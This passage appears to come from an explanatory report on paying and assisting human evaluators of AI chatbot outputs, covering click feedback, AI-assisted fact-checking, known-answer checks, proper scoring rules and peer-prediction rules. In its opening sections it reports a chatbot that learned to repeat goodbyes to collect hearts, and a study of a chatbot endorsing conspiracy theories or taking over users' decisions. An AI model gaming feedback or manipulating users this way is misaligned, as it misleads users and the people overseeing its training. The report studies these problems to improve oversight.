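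The team gives no figures for these patterns, and people may click differently when they want medical advice instead of entertainment. Clicks were still informative, since predicted thumbs-up scores largely agreed, in a small study, with a reward model trained on paid annotators' preferences. The team used predicted clicks to help choose which replies to train on, but judged them too easy to exploit to serve as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

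An earlier Meta experiment did use clicks as a direct reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart. About 0.1% of replies got one, and the training data treated every other reply as a negative example, so nearly all of the "rejections" were replies on which users had given no feedback. They then trained two versions of the chatbot, one with a moderate weight on the heart score and one with a high weight, and tested both on users.

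| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The version with the high weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user had typed something unclear. Users often gave hearts as a conversation closed, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts. Predicting hearts more accurately would not have solved the problem, because hearts were a poor measure of whether a reply was helpful.

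### What a click sincerely reports

A user who gives a heart to a friendly goodbye isn't lying. A thumbs-up can also be a sincere reaction, whether the answer solved a problem, the user is grateful, or the user enjoyed being agreed with. But a label can be sincere in the earlier sense only if the requester has set a standard for approval, and a thumbs-up button doesn't specify one. A developer who records all these reactions as "this output is acceptable" is therefore making a mistake.

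Users also rate advice before they know how it turns out. Someone who thanks the chatbot for the ibuprofen answer hasn't yet taken the tablets. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to find conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude might distort a user's beliefs or take over personal decisions. In the feedback data, users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

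In about 50 instances, users sent a message Claude had drafted, for example to a partner or a relative, and later regretted it. One wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition". The study doesn't show whether these users had earlier clicked thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may want to hand decisions over. Regret wouldn't reveal every bad answer, since most users who had acted on conspiracy theories Claude endorsed went on believing them.

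*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes giving less weight to pairwise comparisons from people who are unlikely to know the answer. A developer can try the same with approve-or-reject judgements, but this helps only if someone else knows the answer.

### Giving evaluators AI help

If evaluators approve faulty outputs because they can't see the faults, the requester can try to show them. The most detailed test comes from Google DeepMind, where Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had crowd workers check whether sentences written by the Gemini model were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict. The researchers varied how much of this the workers saw. These are the workers' accuracy rates on 280 sentences about which the assistant was unsure:

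| What the workers saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Showing everything helped most when the assistant was right but misled people when it was wrong, and overall it gave no significant improvement. Evidence alone raised accuracy when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Another group saw one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", and did about as well as people with no help. The figures combine false approvals with false rejections, so they don't show how much each changed.

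The benefit of evidence disappeared with practice. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of workers, unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing the assistant's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made these workers less accurate. A requester who tests an assistant on new recruits could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about experienced evaluators.

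Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a similar asymmetry when people answered questions themselves rather than approving an output. Seeing an AI's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had got right. On questions the AI had got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance.

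They also tried splitting each task into smaller questions. This helped with some long texts and searches, but not with tasks where people had to detect deception. In those tasks, the AI split the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, into questions, but included none about whether anyone was behaving suspiciously. An evaluator with a checklist about dosage and side effects could likewise overlook a missing warning about blood thinners.

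*EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI's assessments of teaching videos and asked experts to check them. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. In signal detection terms, these rates give a d′ of about 1.1 and a lenient criterion of 0.72, so the experts missed errors partly because they were reluctant to object. Clearer instructions about the consequences of missed errors might therefore have helped.

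An AI assistant helps reviewers more when it is usually right. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who checked legal requests for a ruling against someone who hadn't responded to a lawsuit. The assistant was more accurate than unassisted reviewers on every requirement. Reviewers who used it caught most of its mistakes, and gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost by following incorrect ones.

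Giving evaluators more time is a simpler remedy, and it should help most when the evidence is in front of them. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task, so readers can do the task given enough time. Reading a 3,800-word passage at 250 words a minute takes about 15 minutes, which costs $4.50 per label at $18 an hour. But the evaluator of the ibuprofen answer could reread it for 15 minutes and still not notice that a warning was missing.

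An AI assistant might point out the missing warning, but it could also miss the same errors as the model that wrote the answer, especially if the two models had similar training. If every evaluator sees the same mistaken verdict from the assistant, a majority vote won't correct it. Training on assisted labels also selects for errors that both the evaluator and the assistant miss. An assistant that caught most faults in the old model's outputs may catch far fewer in the new model's, so the requester has to retest it on the new model's errors.

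## Paying evaluators by checking against known answers

A requester that already has the correct labels for some outputs can use them to pay evaluators for reading carefully. It can also adjust the pay to set how sure evaluators must be before they approve an output.

### Two prices set the bar

Suppose the requester pays a for a correct approval, b for a correct rejection and nothing for a wrong label. An evaluator who believes that an output is acceptable with probability p expects to earn pa by approving it and (1 − p)b by rejecting it. They do better to approve if pa ≥ (1 − p)b, which is the same as

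p ≥ b / (a + b)

If correct approvals and correct rejections pay the same, evaluators earn more by approving whenever they think an answer is more than 50% likely to be acceptable. To raise that bar to 90%, the payment for a correct rejection (b) must be nine times the payment for a correct approval (a), for example 90 cents and 10 cents. Someone who thinks an answer is 80% likely to be acceptable then expects 8 cents from approving it and 18 cents from rejecting it, so they reject. The ratio b/a replaces the stakes in the earlier cut-off formula, so evaluators no longer have to guess how bad each mistake would be.

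The prices also affect whether reading the outputs is worthwhile for an evaluator. When 10% of outputs were unacceptable and all correct labels earned the same, the evaluator with d′ = 1.5 needed a bonus of about $128 per correct label to justify five minutes of reading. If a correct rejection instead earns nine times as much as a correct approval (b = 9a), approving everything and rejecting everything both earn 0.9a per output on average. An evaluator who reads, and labels 77% of each kind correctly, earns 1.39a. The extra earnings cover the $1.50 cost of reading once a is about $3.05 and b about $27.45. The requester then pays $4.24 per label on average, compared with about $117 under equal prices.

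This assumes that $27.45 is worth nine times as much to the evaluator as $3.05. Most people dislike risk, so the ratio is probably somewhat lower. If someone valued each payment by its square root, the larger sum would be worth only three times as much to them, and their bar would be 75%. The requester can avoid the problem by paying in chances to win a fixed prize, say a 10% chance for a correct approval and a 90% chance for a correct rejection. Anyone who wants to maximise their chance of winning will then use the 90% bar, whatever their attitude to risk.

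### Asking for the probability itself

The requester could instead ask how likely the output is to be acceptable, and pay using a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people expect to earn most by stating the probability they actually believe. Paying in proportion to the probability given to the correct answer doesn't work, because someone who believes 80% would expect to earn most by saying 100%. The confidence payments in Wen and colleagues' programming task were not proper either, since someone who was 60% sure did best by claiming certainty.

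The best-known example is the quadratic rule. If the evaluator states a probability q, it pays 1 − (1 − q)² when the output is acceptable and 1 − q² when it isn't. An evaluator who believes p then expects

1 − p + p² − (p − q)²

This is highest when q = p. If the requester treats the payment as a chance of winning a prize, someone who believes 80% faces these choices:

| Stated probability | Chance of prize if acceptable | Chance of prize if unacceptable | Overall chance for someone who believes 80% |
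|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The quadratic rule pays exactly what the two-price scheme would pay on average if the bar were chosen at random. Suppose that after the evaluator answers, the requester draws a bar t at random between 0 and 1 and counts the answer as an approval if q is at least t. The requester then pays 2(1 − t) for a correct approval and 2t for a correct rejection, which are the right prices for a bar of t. Evaluators who don't know which bar will apply do best to state the probability they believe, because it leads to the choice with the higher expected payment at every bar.

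Like ratings, stated probabilities let the requester change the threshold for approval later. But they measure the evaluator's doubt rather than the output's quality. An evaluator who is certain that a necessary warning is missing will state 0%, and so will one who is certain that the dose is ten times too high, even if the second error is much worse.

### Checking only some of the labels

The calculations so far assume that the requester checks every label. In practice it can check only a few. If it checks each label with probability r, and reading raises the evaluator's chance of being right by Δ, reading is worthwhile when

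r × Δ × (pay if right − pay if wrong) > cost of reading

In the first bonus example, reading cost $1.50 and raised accuracy from 70% to 90%, so a bonus of $7.50 was enough if the requester checked every label. If the requester checks only one label in ten, the bonus has to be $75. The average payout is $6.75 per label in both cases, so checking less often reduces the number of known answers needed but doesn't reduce spending on bonuses.

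Fining evaluators for mistakes costs the requester less than paying bonuses. Someone who labels 100 outputs without reading them saves $150 worth of time. If the requester checks ten of those labels, a careless evaluator can expect three mistakes and a careful one can expect one, so a fine of $75 per mistake cancels the saving. The careful evaluator still expects to lose $75 per 100 labels, so the fee must be at least $2.25 per label to cover both the fines and the time. That is a third of what the bonuses cost, but few people would accept a job where one honest mistake costs four hours' pay. Requesters more often withhold payment for a whole batch or stop sending work, which is also a large penalty for one failed check.

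### Why a more precise test helps less than expected

A requester can reduce the role of luck by basing one bonus on many known-answer questions. Liu and colleagues analyse this with their contract model, a principal-agent model from economics. The requester estimates the worker's unseen effort from the answers to n questions and pays a bonus if the estimate passes a cut-off.

If workers always made the same effort, comfortably above the pass mark, the chance of one failing by bad luck would shrink exponentially as the number of test questions, n, grew. If 10% of diligent workers failed a 25-question test, about 0.01% would fail a 100-question test. But workers adjust their effort to the test. When it is short, they have to aim well above the pass mark to be safe. As it gets longer and more precise, they can reduce their effort towards the mark and still expect to pass.

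In the simplest version of the model, the extra chance of passing that a worker gets from slightly more effort follows a bell curve centred on the pass mark, which becomes taller and narrower as n grows. The worker stops adding effort when this gain no longer covers the cost. That happens at a distance above the pass mark proportional to √(log n / n), and the chance of failing there is of order

1/√(n log n)

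At that rate, going from 25 questions to 100 cuts failures by a factor of only about 2.4. Liu and colleagues prove that no pass-or-fail bonus can guarantee a better rate in general. The company can still get the level of effort it wants by adjusting the pass mark and the bonus. But some workers who make that effort will fail, and workers who dislike risk need higher pay to accept that possibility. If workers didn't mind risk, a single question would be enough.

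Paying for the average score across the questions does better, because the company's loss from not seeing workers' effort then shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Liu and colleagues still see an advantage in the pass-or-fail version because it gives the company clearer control over how much effort workers make.

### Choosing the questions

Liu and colleagues derive two requirements for known-answer questions. The answer must be certain, since an apparent mistake on a disputed question may only be a difference of opinion. The question must also look like the rest of the work, or people will concentrate on the checks and rush everything else.

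They tested this on pairwise comparisons, a setting related to approving single outputs. They used a reward model to estimate which of two responses people would prefer, then selected the pairs where it was most certain. In most of the six datasets, the model agreed with the recorded human choice on more than 90% of the top tenth of pairs, ranked by its certainty. They suggest that experts could then remove any unsuitable questions.

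In their experiment, 90 people on the recruitment site Prolific each chose the safer response in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were checks, and participants who got both right received a bonus worth half their base pay. For half the participants, the checks were ordinary pairs that the reward model had selected. For the rest, the same pairs came with an instruction to select a particular response.

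| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, passed both checks | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking pair | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Pair with an explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking checks separated accurate from inaccurate participants somewhat better, with a gap of 11 percentage points instead of 7. There were only 45 people in each group, so that difference could easily be chance. The experiment can't show whether the bonus made people more careful, because everyone was eligible for it and only the choice of questions varied.

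### A hierarchy of checks

Known-answer questions cost money to prepare, and labelling them produces no labels the requester needed. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2017) proposes having a supervisor check some of the ordinary work instead. It first shows why this becomes expensive with a large workforce.

In their model, evaluators choose how careful to be, and each further reduction in their error rate takes more effort than the last. Suppose each evaluator labels 20 outputs, and lowering an error rate of 10% by one percentage point takes one cent's worth of effort per output. The supervisor checks one of the 20 labels with probability r and imposes a penalty C if it is wrong. Lowering the error rate by a point costs the evaluator 20 cents in total and saves them rC/100 in expected penalties, so they will keep it below 10% if rC is more than $20.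 With a penalty of $25, the supervisor must check more than 80% of the evaluators. That is over 6,700 checks for 8,420 evaluators, and the number of checks grows in proportion to the number of evaluators.

The alternative is to arrange the evaluators in a tree. The supervisor relabels one output from each of 20 evaluators. Each of those 20 relabels one output from each of 20 people below them, and so on. Three levels hold 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 evaluators, and the supervisor does only 20 checks. Everyone does the same kind of work, and nobody knows which of their outputs someone else has also labelled. An evaluator pays the penalty if their label differs from the label given by the person above them.

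The evaluator one level up can be wrong too, which weakens the incentive slightly. If they err 10% of the time, an evaluator who lowers their own error rate by one percentage point reduces the chance of a mismatch by only 0.8 points. The penalty must then be at least $20/0.8 = $25, however deep the tree is. Evaluators at the top are careful because the supervisor checks them. Evaluators on the next level know this, so being careful is best for them too, and the same reasoning applies to each level below. de Alfaro and colleagues prove that the only equilibrium in this model is for everyone to be careful. The result still holds if the supervisor sometimes makes mistakes, and it extends to evaluators of varying skill if they are good enough on average.

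Evaluators must know their level for this to work. If they don't, each will reason that the person above them is probably another ordinary evaluator, not the supervisor. So if everyone else approves everything, the safest choice is to approve everything too.

The proof also assumes that each checker is usually right about any given output. The evaluator who knows that ibuprofen is dangerous with blood thinners will be penalized for rejecting the answer if the person checking them has never heard of the interaction. The supervisor's incentive therefore reaches much further down the tree than the supervisor's knowledge does. de Alfaro and colleagues limit their yes-or-no model to tasks with an objective answer, and did not test the scheme on people.

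### Recognisable, easy and one-sided questions

Evaluators can identify the known-answer questions by comparing notes, because the same outputs appear in different people's work. In an example from de Alfaro and colleagues, students grading each other's homework could ask whether a friend also had to grade the app where the ball goes through the green wall. To make this harder, a requester can use more questions and replace them often. The requester can also have an expert label a random sample of outputs after the evaluators have finished, so that they can't recognise the checked outputs in advance. De Alfaro and colleagues attribute another approach to Oleson and colleagues, which is to make new questions by inserting common errors into items with known correct answers. For example, a requester could delete the warning from a complete chatbot answer about ibuprofen.

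A harder problem is that questions whose answers are certain tend to be easy. An evaluator who skims will notice a dose that is ten times too high and pass the check, then approve an answer that lacks a necessary warning. Selecting questions with a reward model may make this worse, because the model will be confident mainly about faults it already detects, while the requester most needs human labels for the faults it misses. Experts can write harder questions, but they will disagree about some of them, and evaluators will then lose money for reasonable judgements. Requesters can create a hard question with a certain answer by deleting a warning from a good response, provided the guidelines require that warning.

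Easy questions also barely test what bar evaluators use for approval. The two prices matter most when an evaluator is fairly sure but not certain, and someone who recognises an obvious check is certain. If all the known answers are obvious, evaluators can collect every payment while applying whatever bar they like to the other outputs.

Finally, paying evaluators to match known answers rewards agreement with the requester. This is fine when the requester has set a standard and wants evaluators to apply it. But suppose the requester wants to know what people think of a joke and has already recorded it as acceptable. If 30% of evaluators find the joke demeaning, they will learn to approve it anyway. The requester can avoid this by checking only matters that the facts or the guidelines settle and leaving contested outputs unscored, but evaluators who can tell the two apart then have no financial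 reason to think hard about the contested ones.

### Whether performance pay improves the work

*Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared social and financial incentives for crowd workers who analysed content online. Most of the incentives had weak effects, but workers were more accurate when the researchers asked them to think about how others would answer and attached a financial incentive to this.

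In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) point out that the bonuses in that experiment were only 3 cents on top of a 30-cent fee. They ran their own experiments on Amazon's crowdsourcing site with a 50-cent fee and usually a $1 bonus.

In one task, workers judged whether each of 20 pairs of images was identical, and earned a bonus if they got 80% right. Of the tasks tested, this is the closest to approving or rejecting outputs. Workers who could earn the bonus were more accurate than those who received only the 50-cent fee and those who received a guaranteed $1.50, so the condition on the payment mattered as well as the amount.

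In another experiment, workers looked for 20 spelling mistakes that the researchers had inserted into an article. A $1 bonus for finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found led to 1.3 more corrections on average. A guaranteed extra dollar had the same effect but cost the requester $1.50 per worker instead of $0.97. A 5-cent bonus had little or no effect. The exact target mattered less, although requiring workers to find every mistake that others had found gave no clear improvement, perhaps because some people gave up.

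Workers also found 1.5 fewer mistakes when the researchers guaranteed the ordinary fee to anyone who found at least one. Ho and colleagues infer that people normally fear that a requester will refuse to pay for poor work. A flat fee may therefore give evaluators some incentive if they believe someone might check their work.

Bonuses made no significant difference when workers transcribed handwriting, where accuracy was already 95%, or recordings of people with strong accents, where it was 75%. Ho and colleagues suggest that bonuses help only when more effort leads to better work. Workers who took longer did better in the image and spelling tasks, but not significantly so in the two transcription tasks. The researchers advise requesters to run a small trial at a fixed fee and see whether slower workers are more accurate. This is only a correlation across four tasks, but it fits the emissions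 experiment described earlier, where time spent barely predicted accuracy and the bonus had no reliable effect. A bonus might help an evaluator catch a typo, but it probably won't help them catch an unfamiliar drug interaction unless they have time to look things up.

### Explaining the payment can backfire

Even a proper scoring rule works only if people respond to it as the theory predicts. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the prize version of the quadratic rule on students. They told participants the chance that a computer had selected a red urn, such as 80%, and asked them to report that chance. Participants only had to repeat the number, so the researchers knew what an honest report would be.

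All participants learned that accurate reports gave them the best chance of an $8 prize. Some also saw how each report would change their chances, as in the table above. When participants saw these figures, 41.5% of reports were false, compared with 21.7% when they didn't. When the true chance was not 50%, the rates were 52.8% with the figures and 20.3% without them.

The false reports of people who saw the figures tended towards 50%, and the table suggests why. Someone who believes 80% but says 70% lowers their overall chance of winning by only 1 percentage point, and raises their chance in the unlucky case from 36% to 51%. That may appeal to people who want some protection against bad luck or who find it hard to combine the two chances. With a calculator that combined the chances, false reports no longer tended towards 50%, but 32.5% of reports were still false. Other participants started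 without the figures and saw only their chance of winning after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the original data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the bias towards the centre. In the conference slides *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, Sun (2022) reports that revealing the incentives also increased false reports under a different truth-rewarding scheme. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude in a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, that the incentives in the most popular methods for eliciting beliefs discourage truthful reports.

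These experiments asked for probabilities, which allow answers near the middle. An approve-or-reject label doesn't, but the two-price scheme could confuse people in a different way. With a 90% bar, an evaluator earns more by rejecting an answer that they think is 80% likely to be fine, and someone who sees only the prices may suspect a trick or feel that rejecting the answer would be dishonest. It is probably better to tell evaluators to reject anything they are less than 90% sure is fine, explain that the pay rewards following this rule, and give the formula to anyone who asks. When Danz and colleagues offered the details on request, only one of 60 participants wanted them.

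## Paying evaluators by comparing their answers with each other

A requester who doesn't know the correct labels can still pay each evaluator by comparing their labels with another evaluator's. Two people who read the same output carefully react to the same faults, so each one's honest verdict is evidence about the other's. An evaluator who hasn't read the output lacks this evidence, so a payment rule can pay careful readers more.

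Suppose that evaluators who read an output come away with a private verdict of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" and no finer impression. 90% of outputs are acceptable. Each evaluator's verdict is right 80% of the time for both kinds of output, and their errors are independent. When two of them read the same output, the chances are as follows:

| | Second evaluator: acceptable | Second evaluator: unacceptable |
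|---|---|---|
| First evaluator: acceptable | 58% | 16% |
| First evaluator: unacceptable | 16% | 10% |

### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest rule is to pay both evaluators when their labels match. Two honest evaluators match 68% of the time. But an evaluator who approves everything without reading the outputs matches an honest colleague 74% of the time, and two evaluators who both approve everything always match.

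The rule also discourages honesty among evaluators who have read the output. Someone who has found a fault knows that an honest colleague will still approve the output with probability 16/26, or 62%, so they are more likely to be paid if they approve it too. In general, paying for plain agreement rewards honesty if, whatever an evaluator's verdict, a colleague is more likely to share it than to hold any other (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025, *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*).

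In this example, that condition holds when acceptable and unacceptable outputs are each more common than wrong verdicts. It fails here because only 10% of outputs are unacceptable, while 20% of verdicts are wrong. It would hold if 30% of outputs were unacceptable. Improving a model can therefore make a bonus discourage the honest rejections it used to reward, even though the evaluators are as accurate as before.

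### Subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) introduced a rule for yes-or-no labels that removes the reward for blind agreement. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) describes the rule as a bonus and a penalty. The requester picks an output that both evaluators labelled and gives them a point if their labels match. The requester then picks a second output that one of them labelled and a third that the other labelled, and takes away a point if those two labels match. Labels on unrelated outputs match only because of general habits, such as approving most things, so the penalty cancels the points evaluators would gain from those habits.

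Two honest evaluators match on 68% of shared outputs. On different outputs, they match with probability 0.74² + 0.26², or 61.5%, so each earns an average of about 0.065 points per shared output. Someone who approves everything matches an honest colleague 74% of the time in both cases and earns an average of 0. Two evaluators who both approve everything also earn 0, because they always gain a point for matching on the shared output and lose a point for matching on different outputs.

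To see how the reward depends on skill, let π be the share of unacceptable outputs. Let J be an evaluator's chance of approving an acceptable output minus their chance of approving an unacceptable one. If the two evaluators' errors are independent, then

expected score = 2π(1 − π) × J₁ × J₂

An evaluator whose labels are uninformative has J = 0 and earns nothing on average, whatever the other evaluator does. The evaluators in the example have J = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

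Shnayder and colleagues give a short proof that no pair of strategies earns more than honesty. For each pair of private verdicts, take the chance of seeing that pair on the same output and subtract the chance of seeing it on two different outputs:

| | Other's verdict: acceptable | Other's verdict: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Own verdict: acceptable | +0.0324 | −0.0324 |
| Own verdict: unacceptable | −0.0324 | +0.0324 |

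The expected score is the sum of the cells in which the two labels match. Honest evaluators match in exactly the two positive cells, so no strategy can score higher. An evaluator who always approves gives the same label in both rows, so they match in all of a column or none of it. Each column adds up to zero, so their expected score is zero. Choosing labels at random only averages the scores of non-random strategies, so it can't beat honesty either. The same argument works for any numbers, as long as the diagonal is positive.

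Two evaluators who both reverse every label also match in the positive cells, so they earn as much as two honest evaluators. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2021) notes that rules of this kind generally can't prevent such relabelling. It is probably a minor problem, since the two have to coordinate and neither gains anything. A lone saboteur who reverses their labels loses 0.065 points per output when paired with an honest colleague.

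### Assumptions behind the proof

The outputs must look alike to evaluators before they read them, and the requester must show them in random order. Evaluators also must not know which outputs others are judging too. Shnayder and colleagues prove that an evaluator then gains nothing by switching strategy from one output to the next, so the analysis only has to consider evaluators who use one strategy throughout.

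Real outputs are not so alike. The evaluator who knows that ibuprofen is dangerous with blood thinners may think a colleague is 95% likely to miss the omitted warning. Approving the answer would then earn 0.95 − 0.74 = 0.21 points on average, and rejecting it would lose 0.21. Subtracting 0.74 corrects for how often the colleague approves outputs in general, but not for what the evaluator knows about this one. Evaluators therefore still have an incentive to hide unusual knowledge, as they do when paid for plain agreement, whenever they can tell which faults their colleagues will miss.

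Verdicts must also be positively correlated, meaning that one evaluator's "unacceptable" makes another's more likely. This assumption is reasonable for factual errors but can fail for matters of taste. If two people each enjoy the jokes the other finds demeaning, their honest labels will match less often than chance and both will lose points. Kamble, Marn and colleagues (2018), in *A Truth Serum for Large-Scale Evaluations*, suggest first asking people about their preferences, then comparing them only with others who have similar preferences.

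The proof assumes that evaluators care only about their average pay, and that their private views are either a yes or a no. *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) drops the second assumption, which changes how good an output must seem to evaluators before they approve it.

### How much the rule has to pay

In the example, if reading an output takes $1.50 worth of an evaluator's time, a point must be worth at least $23 to make reading worthwhile. The average payout is only $1.50 per output, because evaluators also lose points. But an honest evaluator would lose $23 on about one output in five, so a requester would have to add a flat fee and settle the account after many outputs.

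Even then, over 100 scores based on separate outputs, an honest evaluator would end up with a negative total by bad luck about 15% of the time. Shnayder and colleagues mention a version that calculates the penalty from every pair of different outputs instead of one random pair. With 100 shared outputs, that would reduce the risk to roughly 6%.

The incentive weakens as the model improves. If only 2% of outputs are unacceptable, the expected score falls to 0.014 and a point must be worth $106. This is less of a problem with known-answer questions, because a requester can choose a test set with plenty of bad outputs.

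The rule also allows uninformative equilibria. An equilibrium is when nobody can earn more by changing only their own strategy. If everyone else approves everything, an evaluator who starts reading still earns 0 on average, so they have no reason to start. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort becomes essentially the only equilibrium if each output has some chance, however small, of going to a trusted evaluator who labels it honestly. The requester doesn't need to know who the trusted evaluators are. In practice, the chance can't be too small. If one colleague in a hundred is honest and the rest approve everything, honesty earns 0.0006 points per output, and a point would have to be worth about $2,300 to get the first careless evaluator to read.

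### Rules that use a single output

Earlier rules compared labels on one output at a time. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, who introduced peer prediction in 2005, treated each label as a forecast of another evaluator's label. In the example, an evaluator who judges the output acceptable should think a colleague 78% likely to approve it, and one who judges it unacceptable should think a colleague 62% likely to. The requester converts each label into the matching forecast and sets the payment with a proper scoring rule, such as the quadratic rule used for known answers. Evaluators can then expect to earn the most by labelling outputs honestly, if their colleagues do too.

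*Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2020) points out that this requires the requester to know all the probabilities in advance, and that evaluators can earn more by ignoring the output. Honesty is an equilibrium, but under the quadratic rule honest evaluators in the example receive only 0.81 on average. If everyone approves everything, they each receive 0.95, because each approval is scored as a 78% forecast that another evaluator will approve, which always happens.

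Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) removes the need to know the probabilities by asking evaluators a second question, such as "What share of other evaluators will reject this answer?" Evaluators earn more if their label turns out to be more common than people predicted, and more if their own prediction is accurate. An evaluator who has found a fault expects 38% of others to reject the output, while one who has found none expects 22%. Each therefore expects their own verdict to be more common than the other group predicts, and expects to earn the most by reporting it.

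Honesty is also the best-paid equilibrium under Prelec's rule, but Dasgupta and Ghosh note that this guarantee needs an unlimited number of evaluators for each output. Many requesters collect only three labels per output. Dasgupta and Ghosh also describe a later version that works with small groups, but evaluators can earn the maximum under it by giving the same answer every time. Shnayder and colleagues add that people are bad at reasoning about probabilities.

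Several impossibility results explain why these rules require so much. Kamble and colleagues cite a proof that no rule for a single output can reward honesty without some information about evaluators' beliefs. Shnayder and colleagues cite two more results. Jurca and Faltings showed in 2005 that when two evaluators give only yes-or-no labels on one output, any rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. Waggoner and Chen showed in 2014 that peer payments always have at least one uninformative equilibrium. Comparing labels across several outputs gets around Jurca and Faltings' result by making uninformative labelling unprofitable, but no payment formula can get around Waggoner and Chen's.

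### Finer labels, fewer outputs and rare matches

The subtraction rule can fail when evaluators have more than two options. Suppose two evaluators grade outputs from 1 to 5, and when one would give a 1, the other would often give a 2. Both can earn more by reporting 1 whenever they would honestly give a 1 or a 2. Shnayder and colleagues propose a rule called correlated agreement, which counts two grades as a match if they occur on the same output more often than chance would predict. Under this rule, no pair of strategies earns evaluators more than honesty does, and evaluators who ignore the output always earn less. When there are only two options and evaluators' answers are positively correlated, correlated agreement is the same as the subtraction rule.

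Shnayder and colleagues checked how often this matters using 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave each other's work, a different setting from rating AI outputs. The simpler rule's condition held for about a third of the questions with three options and for none with more. But correlated agreement can't distinguish between two grades that are correlated with all the same grades. Shnayder and colleagues also prove that, for some patterns of correlation among three options, no rule of this general form can make honesty strictly better than every other way of answering, except renaming the options.

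Both rules guarantee that honesty is best if the other evaluator is honest too. Kong introduced a rule in 2020 with a stronger guarantee, which Kong (2021) explains in *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks*. Honesty maximises an evaluator's expected pay whatever strategy the other person uses, as long as each of them uses the same strategy for every output. For yes-or-no labels, the expected pay is proportional to

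[P(both approve) × P(both reject) − P(only the first approves) × P(only the second approves)]²

The expression in brackets is the determinant of the table of label pairs, which in the example is 0.58 × 0.10 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.0324. An evaluator who honestly reports every "acceptable" verdict but approves half of the outputs they consider unacceptable halves the determinant, which reduces their expected pay to a quarter. An evaluator who approves everything reduces both to zero. Because the determinant is squared, evaluators with opposite tastes still earn money for honest labels, but a single evaluator who deliberately reverses every label also earns money.

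The requester can estimate the squared determinant by dividing the shared outputs into two batches, computing the determinant from the counts in each, and multiplying the two results. This takes only four outputs. In *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, Kong (2026) proves that any rule needs at least four if it pays nothing on average for unrelated labels and never rewards an evaluator for distorting their verdicts. With n options, the minimum is 2n outputs. If one evaluator grades from 1 to 5 while the other only approves or rejects, any such rule pays the first evaluator nothing on average.

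The four-output result holds only on average, however. In the example, the four-output version pays nothing 97% of the time, pays the full amount 1.6% of the time, and charges the evaluator that amount 1.2% of the time. For the average payment to cover $6 worth of reading, the full amount would have to be about $1,430. A usable version would need far more outputs.

Kamble and colleagues' rule never charges evaluators anything, and it can work even if each person labels a single output. It pays for a match, but pays more for a rare one, in inverse proportion to the square root of how often evaluators match on that label:

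pay for matching on a label = K / √P(both give that label)

With K = $1, matching on "approve" pays 1/√0.58, or $1.31, and matching on "reject" pays 1/√0.10, or $3.16. An evaluator who has found a fault has only a 38% chance of a matching rejection but expects $1.22 from it, compared with $0.81 from approving. In general, honesty pays if

√P(both approve) × √P(both reject) ≥ P(only the first approves)

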